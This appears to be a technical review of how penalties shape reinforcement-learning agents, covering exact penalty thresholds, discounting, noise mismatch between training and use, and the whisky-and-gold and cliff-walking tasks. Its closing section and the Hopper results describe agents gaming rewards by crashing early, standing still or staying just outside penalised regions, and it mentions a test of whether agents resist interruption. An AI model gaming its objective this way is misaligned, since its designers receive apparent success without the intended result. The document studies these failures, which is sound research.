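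In a later study, Ota's group tried giving people better information about their noise by showing them their last 50 results together after each block. This makes the scatter easy to see, but performance did not improve. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* compared types of feedback in 120 people, who made quick eye movements to a bar. Landing on one half of the bar earned points and landing on the other half lost points. Both amounts grew towards the middle, and the penalty was twice the reward. Some groups learned where their eyes had landed and others learned their score, either after each movement or as a summary of the last 30.

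People who received their score after each movement came closest to the best aim and were less loss-averse than the others. This counts against the idea that people mainly lack information about their scatter, because a summary shows scatter more directly than a single score does. But a score after every movement isn't enough to remove the bias. People in the button task received one on all 2,250 trials and were still biased.

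### Competition

Competition changed the bias within a few trials. The study *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents* used the same reaching task as Tanae and colleagues, in which crossing the line scores nothing. Playing alone, people aimed about 0.7 to 1.2 centimetres too close to the line. Some then took turns with a simulated opponent whose movements were as noisy as their own, and tried to outscore it in each block of ten trials. The table shows how much too close to the line they were still aiming in the last 50 trials.

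| Condition | People | Remaining bias (cm) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 10 | 0.88 | 0.58 to 1.18 |
| Opponent with the best aim | 9 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.88 |
| Overcautious opponent | 8 | −0.01 | −0.59 to 0.57 |

Competing against an overcautious opponent removed the average bias, while competing against one who set a perfect example removed only part of it. Watching an overcautious player without competing had no significant effect, and neither did trying to beat a fixed total.

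Competition probably did not teach people to allow for their noise. In the first five trials against an opponent, they pulled back by about a centimetre, and they did the same against human opponents. After that, they moved closer to the line if the opponent did, but followed a retreating opponent much less. The initial retreat happened to cancel most of the original bias, and a cautious opponent gave them little reason to undo it. Their goal had also changed from scoring as much as possible to outscoring the opponent, and a wide range of aims gives a good chance of beating a cautious one.

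The result for the overcautious opponent also comes from only eight people, and its confidence interval includes biases of more than half a centimetre in either direction. Another six people who faced an even more cautious opponent also ended up with no significant bias. Tanae and colleagues later found that competing with a cautious opponent significantly changed people's aim, whereas cooperating with a partner did not. But their competition groups consisted of people from the earlier study, so the competition result is not an independent replication.

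### What carries over to artificial agents

The best aim and the way the expected score changes near it depend only on the noise and the payoff, so both are the same for a person and a machine with the same noise and payoff. In the button task, aiming 100 milliseconds too late lowers the expected score by only 3 per cent but raises the share of late presses from 4 to 10 per cent. An agent that has almost reached the highest possible return can therefore still commit far more violations than the best policy would.

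Like people, agents that learn from rewards have to work out where to aim without being shown. They have to compare average returns that differ little and depend heavily on rare failures. A simulated agent can run 1,600 trials in moments and then millions more, so it can overcome this difficulty in a way that people in a laboratory can't. The human results are a closer guide to robots that learn on real hardware, where each trial takes time and each failure may break something.

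Human attitudes to risk do not carry over to an agent trained to maximise expected return. Such an agent has no reason to value the last few points more than the reward function does, and it has no dislike of alarms. If it aims too close to a penalty, the cause is in the reward function, the learning or the noise, and people's biases in button-pressing tasks do not show which.

Those biases may still affect the people who write reward functions. This is an inference, because none of these experiments asked anyone to set a penalty. Designers also have time to calculate the best aim, while participants had only 700 milliseconds to respond. But designers who rely on intuition face a harder problem than the participants did, because they have to choose a penalty that produces a particular aim in a machine whose noise they have never felt. A designer who assumed a robot's errors were equally large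 in all directions, as people in the drift experiment seemed to assume about their own, would expect it to keep the same distance from a hazard beside it as from one ahead. If its steering were much less precise than its braking, the best policy would keep further from the hazard at the side.

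## When does a penalty forbid something, and when does it only set a price?

An agent that maximises expected return multiplies a penalty by the probability of entering the penalised region, discounts it for any delay, and adds it to the other rewards. The penalty forbids entering the region only if the policy with the highest total never does so. Otherwise it only sets a price, which the agent accepts whenever it gains more by doing so. This applies even to the large negative numbers that designers who set penalties by intuition often take to mean "never".

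### When a finite penalty is enough

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty can work exactly like a prohibition under certain conditions. They start from the fact that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* gives the example of a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is too close to stop in time. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid the forbidden states for ever, and the car left it once braking could no longer prevent the collision. A safe agent therefore has to stay inside the viability kernel, not just outside the penalty region.

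The proof assumes that every action has one certain result, so there is no execution noise. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the agent starts inside the viability kernel, and that an agent that leaves the kernel fails within a fixed number of steps, T, whatever it does.

Under these assumptions, if the penalty L is above some finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure forever and earns as much as any policy that does so. A penalty this large is called an exact penalty, meaning it leads to the same optimal policies as a strict prohibition. Raising it further doesn't change the optimal policies, because an agent following them never incurs it.

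The limit on T matters because if an agent could put off failure indefinitely, discounting could shrink the penalty to almost nothing. Massiani and colleagues point out that in a common mathematical model of walking robots, a robot that is bound to fall can take infinitely many steps before falling. Real robots fall quickly, so assuming a limit can be reasonable even when the model has none.

### Penalties that arrive late

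With a discount factor γ, a penalty delayed by T steps counts for only γ^T of its size. At γ = 0.9, a penalty delayed by 50 steps counts for about 0.5% of its size, so it has to be about 194 times larger to count as much as an immediate one.

Discounting therefore has a strong effect on the threshold. Suppose a task pays between 0 and 1 point per step. An agent that leaves the viability kernel can collect at most 1 point per step until it fails, while an agent that stays inside collects at least 0. Leaving is never worthwhile if the discounted penalty exceeds everything the agent could collect on the way to failure:

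γ^(T+1) · L > 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T+1)

The table gives the penalty that this condition requires. It is always enough, although a smaller one may do in a particular task.

| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure T | Factor needed to offset the delay | Sufficient penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.7 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 194 | 2,150 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 418,000 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1.05 | 7.2 |
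| 0.99 | 50 | 1.7 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.7 | 177 |

An engineer can accidentally weaken a penalty by making the agent act more often. Suppose a robot goes from choosing 10 actions a second to choosing 20. A failure 5 seconds away is now 100 steps away instead of 50. If γ stays at 0.9, the sufficient penalty rises from about 2,150 to 418,000. Changing γ to about 0.949, the square root of 0.9, would keep the discount per second the same.

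A penalty that repeats at every step after failure can be much smaller per step. For this case, Thomas, Luo and Ma show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that a penalty of C per step is enough if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step, and H is the longest time that a doomed agent takes to fail. They used γ = 0.99 and H = 10 in their experiments. With rewards between 0 and 1, C then has to exceed only 0.106, which adds up to about 10.6 over all the steps after failure.

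Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect of delay with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while it falls, and the penalty applies when it hits the floor. Suppose crossing takes 5 seconds and a reward t seconds ahead is multiplied by e^(−t). For a robot starting at the near edge, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 second and 295 if it lasts 5 seconds.

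If the penalty applied at the edge instead of the floor, the thresholds would be only 1.6 and 2.0. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earlier of two linked failures. This works only if the designer knows where the point of no return is, because a penalty that starts too early keeps the agent out of safe states.

Weaker discounting also helps if failure is slow. Making it ten times weaker lowers the threshold for the 5-second fall from 295 to 13. But it raises the threshold for the 1-second fall from 4.4 to 5.4, because the robot gives more weight to the disadvantage of crossing the shelf.

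The rest of the reward function can raise the threshold too. In another example, a simulated satellite has to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. If the satellite earns 1 point per step for resting exactly at its target height and nothing otherwise, any penalty above zero is enough, because the satellite can reach the target from every state in the viability kernel. If it earns the point whenever it is near the target height, at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can score points while speeding past the target on its way to failure. A third reward function subtracts points for high speed and for using the thruster. It requires a penalty of 136, because keeping the satellite safe can lose it many points.

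### When noise can always cause a violation

Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to noisy systems if there is a set of states where the agent can stay despite any disturbance. Russell and Norvig's grid has such a set, so a penalty of 1.92 was enough to remove all violations there with the usual negative reward per move.

If noise can carry the agent into the penalty region from anywhere, as normally distributed errors can, this set is empty. No policy can then rule out violations, and a larger penalty can only make them rarer. In the earlier target example with σ = 0.5, raising L from 100 to 10,000 reduces violations from about one in 1,240 attempts to about one in 120,000, but the share of hits falls from 80 to 38 per cent.

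### The price of a risky route

Suppose a robot can take a path along an edge or a detour that earns 2 points less. The edge path has 10 exposed steps, and at each one the robot slips over the edge with probability q. The robot can't fall on the detour. A fall subtracts L from the reward, at most once per trip, and doesn't otherwise change it.

The probability of a fall on the edge path is 1 − (1 − q)^10, so the robot takes that path if

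L < 2 / (1 − (1 − q)^10)

| Chance of a slip per step | Chance of a fall on the edge path | Edge path is best if L is below | Best route at L = 100 | Falls per 1,000 trips at L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5 | Detour | 0 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 21 | Detour | 0 |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 101 | Edge | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 201 | Edge | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2,001 | Edge | 1 |

A penalty of 100 keeps the robot off the edge only if slips are common. A designer might test the penalty on a robot that slips on 1 per cent of steps, see no falls, and conclude that the penalty forbids the edge. After an upgrade that reduces slips to 0.1 per cent, the robot travels along the edge and falls on 10 of every 1,000 trips. The reward function has not changed, and the robot still follows the best policy for it.

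The indifference point is the probability of failure at which a gamble and a safe alternative have the same expected reward. Here it is 2/L, or 2 per cent at L = 100, which is the largest risk the robot will take to save 2 points. If roadworks made the detour score 20 points lower than the edge path, the robot would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. A penalty therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on risk, because the limit also depends on how much the agent gains by taking the risk.

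If the two policies differ in risk by more than zero, the threshold for L is

extra cost of the safer policy / reduction in the probability of a violation

Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that more noise requires a larger penalty, the opposite of the route example. In their lava grid, the penalty their algorithm learned grew as the chance of a random move rose from 0 to 0.5. The results differ because the necessary penalty depends on the gap in risk between policies. On the terrace, noise makes the edge riskier but leaves the detour safe, so the gap widens and a smaller penalty is enough. In the lava grid, random moves can make every route dangerous. If this narrows the gap between two policies, the agent needs a larger penalty to prefer the safer one. In a smaller example with two relevant policies, the gap is 1 − 2p, where p measures the randomness. When p rises from 0 to 0.4, the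 gap falls from 1 to 0.2, which makes the necessary penalty five times larger even if the safer policy gives up the same amount of other reward.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of a violation, which may be above zero. If the agent has a finite number of policies and each finishes the task in a finite expected time, some finite penalty is always large enough to make the agent prefer a safe policy. This is because there is a smallest gap in risk between the safest policies and the others. An agent that can aim anywhere on a line has no such gap, because it can always reduce the risk slightly by aiming a little farther from the hazard.

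They also give a formula for a sufficient penalty, which multiplies the range of rewards per step by D/C. D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish, and C is meant to measure how much the agent's choices affect its safety. But by their definition, C is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state. Russell and Norvig's grid has such policies, so the formula gives no finite penalty there, even though a penalty of 1.92 is enough. Their algorithm avoids the problem by leaving out C and estimating the penalty from the highest and lowest returns that the agent expects.

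A penalty is also poorly suited to enforcing a fixed limit on risk. Suppose the designer accepts risks of up to 5 per cent, and the agent can choose between actions with risks of 4.9 and 5.1 per cent. If the riskier action earns 1 point more, L has to exceed 500 to rule it out, and the closer the two risks are, the larger L has to be. An appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* outlines a penalty meant to always enforce such a limit, but the derivation divides by a negative quantity without reversing the inequality. If rewards are never negative, no positive penalty satisfies the condition as it stood before that division. The designer can instead set the limit directly with an explicit constraint, which a later section covers.

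### The case against a very large penalty

A designer might respond by setting L to a million. If the conditions of the theorem hold, this leaves the best policy unchanged. But if every policy carries some risk, a very large penalty can make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose a delivery by the detour earns 50 points after subtracting all time penalties, and the detour has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fall. Once L exceeds 500,000, the robot does best to stay at the depot.

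An agent can also stop acting at much smaller penalties because it hasn't yet learned to act well. Suppose reaching a goal earns 10 points. An untrained agent reaches it on 5 per cent of attempts and falls on 20 per cent, so its attempts lose points on average once L, the penalty for a fall, exceeds 2.5. A trained agent that reaches the goal on 95 per cent of attempts and falls on 0.1 per cent gains from trying as long as L is below 9,500. When L is between these two values, the agent should learn the task, but its early experience favours standing still, as with the car that never moves.

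*RLVP* (2026), which penalises bad steps while rewarding success at the task, warns that a policy can drift into avoiding penalties without doing anything useful if the penalty becomes the main learning signal. It calls this the inaction trap. To prevent it, the paper proposes rewarding good behaviour as well as penalising bad behaviour, and starting training with a few demonstrations so that the agent has some good behaviour to learn from. Without the extra reward, learning was slower and less stable. Removing the penalty and training on success alone led to many violations.

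Large penalties also make the return noisier, which makes it harder to learn about everything else. Suppose two routes each carry a 0.1 per cent risk of a fall, and one otherwise earns 1 point less per trip. At L = 100, an agent needs about 80 trips on each route to be reasonably sure which is better (a difference of two standard errors). At L = 10,000, it needs about 800,000. The number of trips grows with the square of the penalty, because a single fall can outweigh thousands of small differences in reward. Methods that use sampled returns to estimate how to change a policy have the same problem, and a batch that contains a fall can change the policy much more than one that doesn't.

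Recent experiments suggest that the practical cost of a large penalty can be much lower than this. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, trained agents to explore a small grid as evenly as possible while keeping a safety cost within a limit. They penalised the square of any excess over the limit, multiplied by a coefficient β. The number of training rounds before the policy settled rose with β:

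| Penalty coefficient β | Training rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |

A coefficient 20,000 times larger made training take only about 4.5 times as long. Once β was large enough to enforce the limit, increasing it further barely changed the final exploration score. The results were similar in a harder task, where the agent had to swing up a pole on a moving cart. For values of β from 10 to 200, the average final score stayed between 787 and 826, with a spread of more than 200 points between runs.

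This is evidence against the idea that a large penalty necessarily ruins the policy. The mathematical guarantee in the same paper is much more pessimistic, allowing for a batch size that grows with β² and a number of updates that grows with β, so ten times the penalty could require up to 1,000 times as much data. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the guarantee calls for larger batches than necessary.

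However, the squared penalty is probably easier to learn from than a fixed penalty for each fall. It depends on the estimated average cost over a whole batch of runs, and it disappears once that average is within the limit. A fixed penalty of L applies at every fall, however rare falls have become, and keeps adding noise to the return. Unlike a fixed penalty, though, the squared penalty barely penalizes a very small excess over the limit, so enforcing the limit more exactly requires an ever larger β.

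When Thomas, Luo and Ma tried several fixed penalties on simulated robots, larger ones led to substantially fewer violations during training but slower progress on the task. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which introduces a competing method, argues that penalties need careful tuning, and often have to be large, to avoid either overcautious policies or persistent violations.

Even a penalty above the exact threshold guarantees only that the best policy is safe. Training usually only approximates that policy, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. Rewarding the agent for keeping its choices random during training can also shift the threshold. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that a learned policy may violate constraints,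 especially in situations unlike those it trained on. It shows that if the penalty is large enough and a policy without violations exists, some actions close to the best policy's satisfy the constraints and still make progress. It uses this result to justify adding a separate controller that enforces the constraints while the robot moves.

For these reasons, Massiani and colleagues suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though in their theory a larger one does no harm. Designers can seldom calculate this threshold, because it depends on the viability kernel and the time to failure, which they rarely know precisely. But they can often lower it by penalising an earlier event or by removing rewards that the agent can collect on its way to failure.

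## What happens when the noise in training differs from the noise in use?

An agent that trains under one level of noise and works under another may misbehave even if its designer chose the penalty well. The simplest example is noise from exploration, which usually stops after training.

### Learning to walk past a cliff

The standard example is cliff walking, a task in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The agent moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. In O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, each move subtracts 1 point, while stepping onto the cliff subtracts 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent always executes the move it chooses, but during training it explores by choosing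 a random move on 10 per cent of its steps.

The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 moves. On each of the ten squares above the cliff, the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of exploring downwards and falling, so the penalty lowers its expected return by about 2.5 points per square, or 25 points in total. A path one row higher takes only two more moves. An agent on that path falls only if it makes two wrong moves in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,600 at each step.

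Two common learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, treat this risk differently. Both keep an estimated value for each action in each square. After every move, they add the reward from that move to an estimate of later rewards, and adjust the old value towards the total. Q-learning bases its estimate of later rewards on the action with the highest value in the new square, whatever the agent does next, while SARSA bases it on the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random.

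Suppose the agent is on the edge, six moves from the goal. Continuing right is worth −6, and going up or left is worth −8. Stepping down is worth −113, which is the penalty plus the 13 moves needed from the start. Q-learning values this square at −6, while SARSA averages over everything the agent might do there:

0.925 × (−6) + 0.05 × (−8) + 0.025 × (−113) ≈ −8.8

Each edge square's value also includes the next square's value, so these losses add up along the path. SARSA therefore learns to walk further from the cliff, as rlbook's *Temporal Difference Learning* explains. Q-learning learns the edge path but falls repeatedly during training because it is still exploring.

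Once exploration stops, Q-learning's path is the right one because every move goes where the agent intends, so it can walk safely along the edge and save at least two moves. SARSA's path is right only if similar random moves continue in use. If the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, SARSA can also learn the edge path, but only late in training. A fall loses more than 100 points and the detour loses only 2, so the edge path becomes the best one only when the agent explores on fewer than about 0.75 per cent of its steps.

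Q-learning accounts for some kinds of noise, but not for the agent's own exploration. If a gust of wind occasionally pushed the agent off the edge, Q-learning would lower the value of the action the agent had chosen, and the agent would learn to keep away from the edge. When the agent steps off while exploring, stepping off is the action it took, so Q-learning lowers the value of that action and not of walking near the edge. An agent that trains by Q-learning in a noise-free simulator may therefore make thousands of random moves and still be unprepared for a noisy motor.

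### What a mismatch costs

In the earlier target example with w = 1 and L = 5, the best aim for σ = 0.25 is 0.056 left of centre, and about one attempt in 80,000 ends in a violation. If σ is actually 0.5, 1.7 per cent of attempts with the same aim end in a violation. The best aim for that noise would reduce this to 0.7 per cent.

The table shows mismatches in both directions, for two penalties. In each row, the agent uses the best aim for the training noise.

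| L | σ in training | σ in use | Violations | Expected reward | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 in 2 million | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.1% | −0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Under 1 in a billion | 0.95 | 1.00 |

At L = 5, training with too little noise more than doubles the violations but lowers the expected reward by only 0.03, so a designer who monitors only the reward could easily miss the increase in violations. At L = 100, the same mistake makes the expected reward negative.

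Training with twice the true noise causes a much smaller loss, at most 0.05 in these examples. But a much larger overestimate can be just as harmful. At L = 100, an agent trained with σ = 1 aims so far to the left that it would almost never hit the target at σ = 0.25.

If σ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.5 and L is 5, the best single aim is 0.22 left of centre, almost the same as when σ is always 0.5. Nearly all the misses happen at the higher noise level, so that level determines the aim. Training on a mixture of noise levels therefore tends to make an agent about as cautious as the noisier conditions require.

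The correlation between errors over time matters as well as their size. Suppose a robot drifts sideways by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If it makes no corrections, its position after 25 steps has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres when the errors are independent, but 25 centimetres when the same error repeats at every step. Most real disturbances, such as wind, fall between these two cases.

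*Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) tested policies on simulated manipulation tasks with and without disturbances that lasted several steps. Every policy succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time without the disturbances. When they were added, the policy that executed several actions between observations did worst on average, a weakness that the noise-free test had not revealed.

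### Keeping safe actions available

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied agents that train without execution noise but face it later. They used entropy regularisation, a training bonus for keeping action choice random. Researchers usually add this bonus to help an agent explore, but here it also kept the agents away from hazards.

The agent maximises its expected return plus α times its expected discounted entropy, where α is the temperature. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero if the agent always picks the same action, and ln n if it picks each of n actions equally often.

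In their version of the cliff grid, a fence removes the downward move from the squares above the cliff, leaving three actions instead of four. The largest possible bonus per step in those squares is therefore α ln 3 instead of α ln 4. At a temperature of 4, this reduces the maximum bonus from 5.5 points to 4.4, a difference larger than the 1-point penalty for each move. The agent therefore tends to avoid these squares and, to a lesser extent, the squares that lead to them. As the temperature rises, its most likely path moves further from the cliff.

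Most real tasks have no fence, so the designer has to use a penalty. Without an entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty can be exact under the conditions in the previous section. With the bonus, no finite penalty is exact, because the best policy gives every action a nonzero probability, proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the value of the action including future bonuses. If an unsafe action is worth 20 points less than the best one, then at α = 1 the agent chooses it about twice for every billion times it chooses the best one. At α = 10, the agent chooses it about 14 times for every 100.

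Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty can make the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer wants. It can also make the most likely action safe in every state from which the agent can still avoid failure. If the designer switches off the randomness after training, so that the agent always takes its most likely action, the resulting policy is safe. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

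A high enough temperature overcomes a fixed penalty. In the grid without a fence, an agent that falls receives the penalty once and stays in the cliff, but it keeps earning the full bonus because all four actions remain available. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, that bonus totals up to 28α, so the designer has to raise the penalty along with the temperature. If a fall ends the run instead, the agent also loses its future bonus. This loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature, so the designer can set a smaller penalty.

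To test whether this caution helps against noise, Massiani and colleagues trained agents on two simulated robots. The first was a pendulum that started upright. It received reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold, and a penalty of 90 for leaning past 90 degrees. The second was Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns points for moving forward and staying upright. The paper's text gives the penalty for falling as 500, but its list of training settings gives 300.

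The experimenters trained 25 agents at each temperature, all without execution noise, and tested each agent for 100 runs at each noise level. In the tests, the agents always took their most likely action, and the experimenters added a random error, drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, at every step. Commands to the pendulum ranged from −2 to 2, and commands to Hopper's joints from −1 to 1. The table shows the average share of runs without a failure.

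| Temperature | Pendulum, ε = 0.8 | Pendulum, ε = 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

Higher temperatures made both robots much more resistant to noise, up to a point. The pendulum stayed closer to upright and therefore earned less reward. Hopper's results varied widely between training runs. At high temperatures, some agents learned a slow hop, while others learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. A motionless robot counts as a success in the table, so some of the apparent improvement may come from agents that learned to stand still.

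The entropy bonus works somewhat like SARSA on the cliff, in that the agent allows for its own randomness during training and stays cautious after the randomness stops. A cautious agent takes unnecessary moves in a noise-free world but does better if real noise replaces exploration. For this reason, when robustness matters, Massiani and colleagues advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training. Their experiments compare only different temperatures, though, and so don't show whether the bonus works better than adding the expected noise to training.

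### Training with disturbed actions

Designers can also prepare an agent for noise by disturbing its actions during training. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, a second neural network, trained to lower the agent's return, disturbs the agent's actions. In one version, this network replaces the agent's action on about 10 per cent of steps, like a sudden push. In the other, it contributes 10 per cent of every action, which resembles a constant force such as an unexpected load.

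On most of the simulated robots, both versions produced agents that coped better than ordinarily trained ones with random actions and changes in the robot's mass. They also performed better when there were no disturbances. But the version with sudden takeovers did worse than ordinary training on a pole-balancing task, possibly because the opponent was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, replaced the opponent with a second estimate of the return, calculated as if the worst possible disturbance within a fixed limit occurred at every future step. The agent maximises a weighted average of the ordinary estimate and the worst-case one. The table gives average returns for Hopper and Ant, a four-legged robot. "Worst" is the most damaging disturbance the researchers tried.

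| Training | Ant, none | Ant, random | Ant, worst | Hopper, none | Hopper, random | Hopper, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,548 | 5,447 | 719 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 621 |
| Random noise | 5,330 | 4,766 | 2,130 | 2,887 | 2,814 | 778 |
| Opponent network | 705 | 439 | 56 | 2,865 | 2,830 | 806 |
| Worst-case estimate | 6,228 | 5,793 | 2,853 | 3,618 | 3,433 | 914 |

Random noise in training helped Hopper cope with random disturbances but made Ant worse at it. So adding noise doesn't always help, even when the test noise is also random. Training against an opponent network ruined Ant's performance, which conflicts with the benefits reported in 2019. The two papers used different learning algorithms, and each team tuned its own method, so comparing their results doesn't show which approach is better.

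These scores are also returns, not counts of violations, so a method that scores well here may still allow many more violations.

The disturbances in training should match those in use. When Nie and colleagues tested agents against disturbances of up to 0.2, those trained with a limit between 0.20 and 0.25 did best. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) first trained simulated legged robots on recorded data without disturbances, then let them practise with faults added to their motor commands. These robots, too, were most robust when the training and test conditions matched.

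The extra practice matters because methods that learn from recordings usually keep the agent close to the recorded actions. Suppose a worn motor delivers only 70 per cent of the commanded force. The agent must command about 43 per cent more to produce the same force, but recordings from an undamaged robot may contain no such commands. Ayabe and colleagues made disturbances more frequent as training progressed. Adjusting the frequency to the agent's performance preserved more of its ability in fault-free conditions than raising the frequency steadily.

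In other recent papers, the agent works out what is wrong during use. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) trains a network to estimate how much strength remains in each of a robot's joints, so that the policy can shift effort to the healthy ones. In *BAPR* (2026), some of a simulated robot's motor commands reverse direction every 250 steps, and the agent isn't told when this happens.

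Once an agent has identified a weak or reversed motor, it can compensate by changing its commands, for example by sending a stronger command to a worn motor. This doesn't work for a random error that the agent doesn't know in advance, so when a motor's output is unpredictable, the agent still has to keep a wider safety margin from anything that is penalized.

An agent can still perform badly when it trains with the same noise it meets in use. In *SafeExplorer*, a running robot that retrained with a noise standard deviation of 0.20 fell 1,659 times on average, compared with 164 times without noise, and its reward dropped by 60 per cent. At that level, the noise was about as large as the actions of the controller meant to keep the robot from falling.

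*Neetyabhas* (2026) applies the same idea outside robotics, in simulated public policy. It uses the version with a constant disturbance, which represents people who disobey the government's instructions, such as those who break a lockdown.

### Agents that change their own noise

So far, the agent has had no control over how noisy its actions are in use. It can affect this noise in the whisky and gold task of Leike and colleagues, where drinking the whisky on the way to the gold earns it 5 points but also raises its exploration rate to 0.9.

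Each step also subtracts 1 point, so drinking raises the agent's score only if the random moves make the trip less than five steps longer. Away from the walls, a drunk agent gets only about one square closer to the coin for every ten moves. The extra steps therefore subtract far more than 5 points unless the coin is very close.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, and it learned to drink the whisky. When they replaced its update rule with SARSA's, it learned to walk around the whisky. Q-learning fails here for the same reason as on the cliff, because it values the position after the drink as if the agent could then walk straight to the coin. A larger penalty per step wouldn't help, since Q-learning estimates an equally short walk whether or not the agent drinks. But Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its updates used three steps of actual experience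 instead of one, because those steps included some of the drunken moves.

The result also depends on which action the agent records. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a smaller version in which, after the agent drinks, a random action replaces its choice 90 per cent of the time. If Q-learning records the action the agent chose, it treats the random moves as part of the environment and can learn that drinking delays the coin. If it records the action that took effect, it can make the original mistake.

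However, recording the action that took effect can be useful for other purposes. In another test world, an interruption sometimes stops the agent partway through its run, and its designers want it not to resist. Rainbow did not resist, but only because Leike and colleagues had modified it to learn from the action that took effect. The same setting can thus make an agent easier to interrupt but less likely to account for its own noise.

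Researchers have adapted whisky and gold for other kinds of agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses it with language models. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the instructions describe the whisky only as an "item" worth 5 points, so the agent has to learn the whisky's effect from experience.

Physical robots face a similar choice when moving faster makes them less accurate. Suppose the delivery robot on the terrace can save 4 seconds by speeding past the pillar, but doing so doubles its steering error from 5 to 10 centimetres. The chance of a fall rises from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent, so speeding up is worthwhile only if the penalty is below about 29. A robot trained as if its steering were always exact would speed up however large the penalty.

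## How do agents get round a penalty?

A penalty of the right size can still fail if some policy avoids it without doing what the designer wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. Krakovna also keeps a list of examples. Her post *Specification gaming examples in AI* limits the list to clear hacks, leaving out solutions that are merely poor. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, gives the sources of the entries, which range from journal articles to a single tweet.

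An agent can get round a penalty by ending the run, doing nothing, or staying just outside the penalised region. It can also benefit from a training method that makes the penalty smaller.

### Ending the run early

Suppose a robot has 200 steps to reach a goal. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, reaching the goal earns 30, and a crash subtracts 10 and ends the run. An attempt takes all 200 steps, and if it fails, time runs out with no further penalty. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected return is

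30p − 200 × 0.1 = 30p − 20

Crashing on the first step scores about −10. For a precise robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, attempting the task has an expected score of 7, so the robot attempts it. If noise lowers its chance of success to 30 per cent, the expected score under the same reward function falls to −11, and the best policy is to crash at once.

The switch comes when p falls to one third. If success depends on a single docking move with normally distributed error, σ has to grow nearly fourfold for p to fall from 0.9 to one third.

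Discounting can hide the problem. At γ = 0.99, the penalties for the 200 steps add up to only 8.7 points, so even a robot with no chance of success loses less by using up its time than by crashing. A designer who moves γ closer to 1, perhaps to give the distant goal more weight, can bring the crashes back.

Irpan (2018) describes a case like this in an essay on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. A colleague was training an agent to move around a room, and walking out of bounds ended the run without a penalty. Negative rewards were common and positive ones were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once. Irpan heard the story second-hand and saw no video, but it is consistent with the calculation for the robot in the example, which would give up whenever its chance of success was below two thirds if there were no penalty for leaving.

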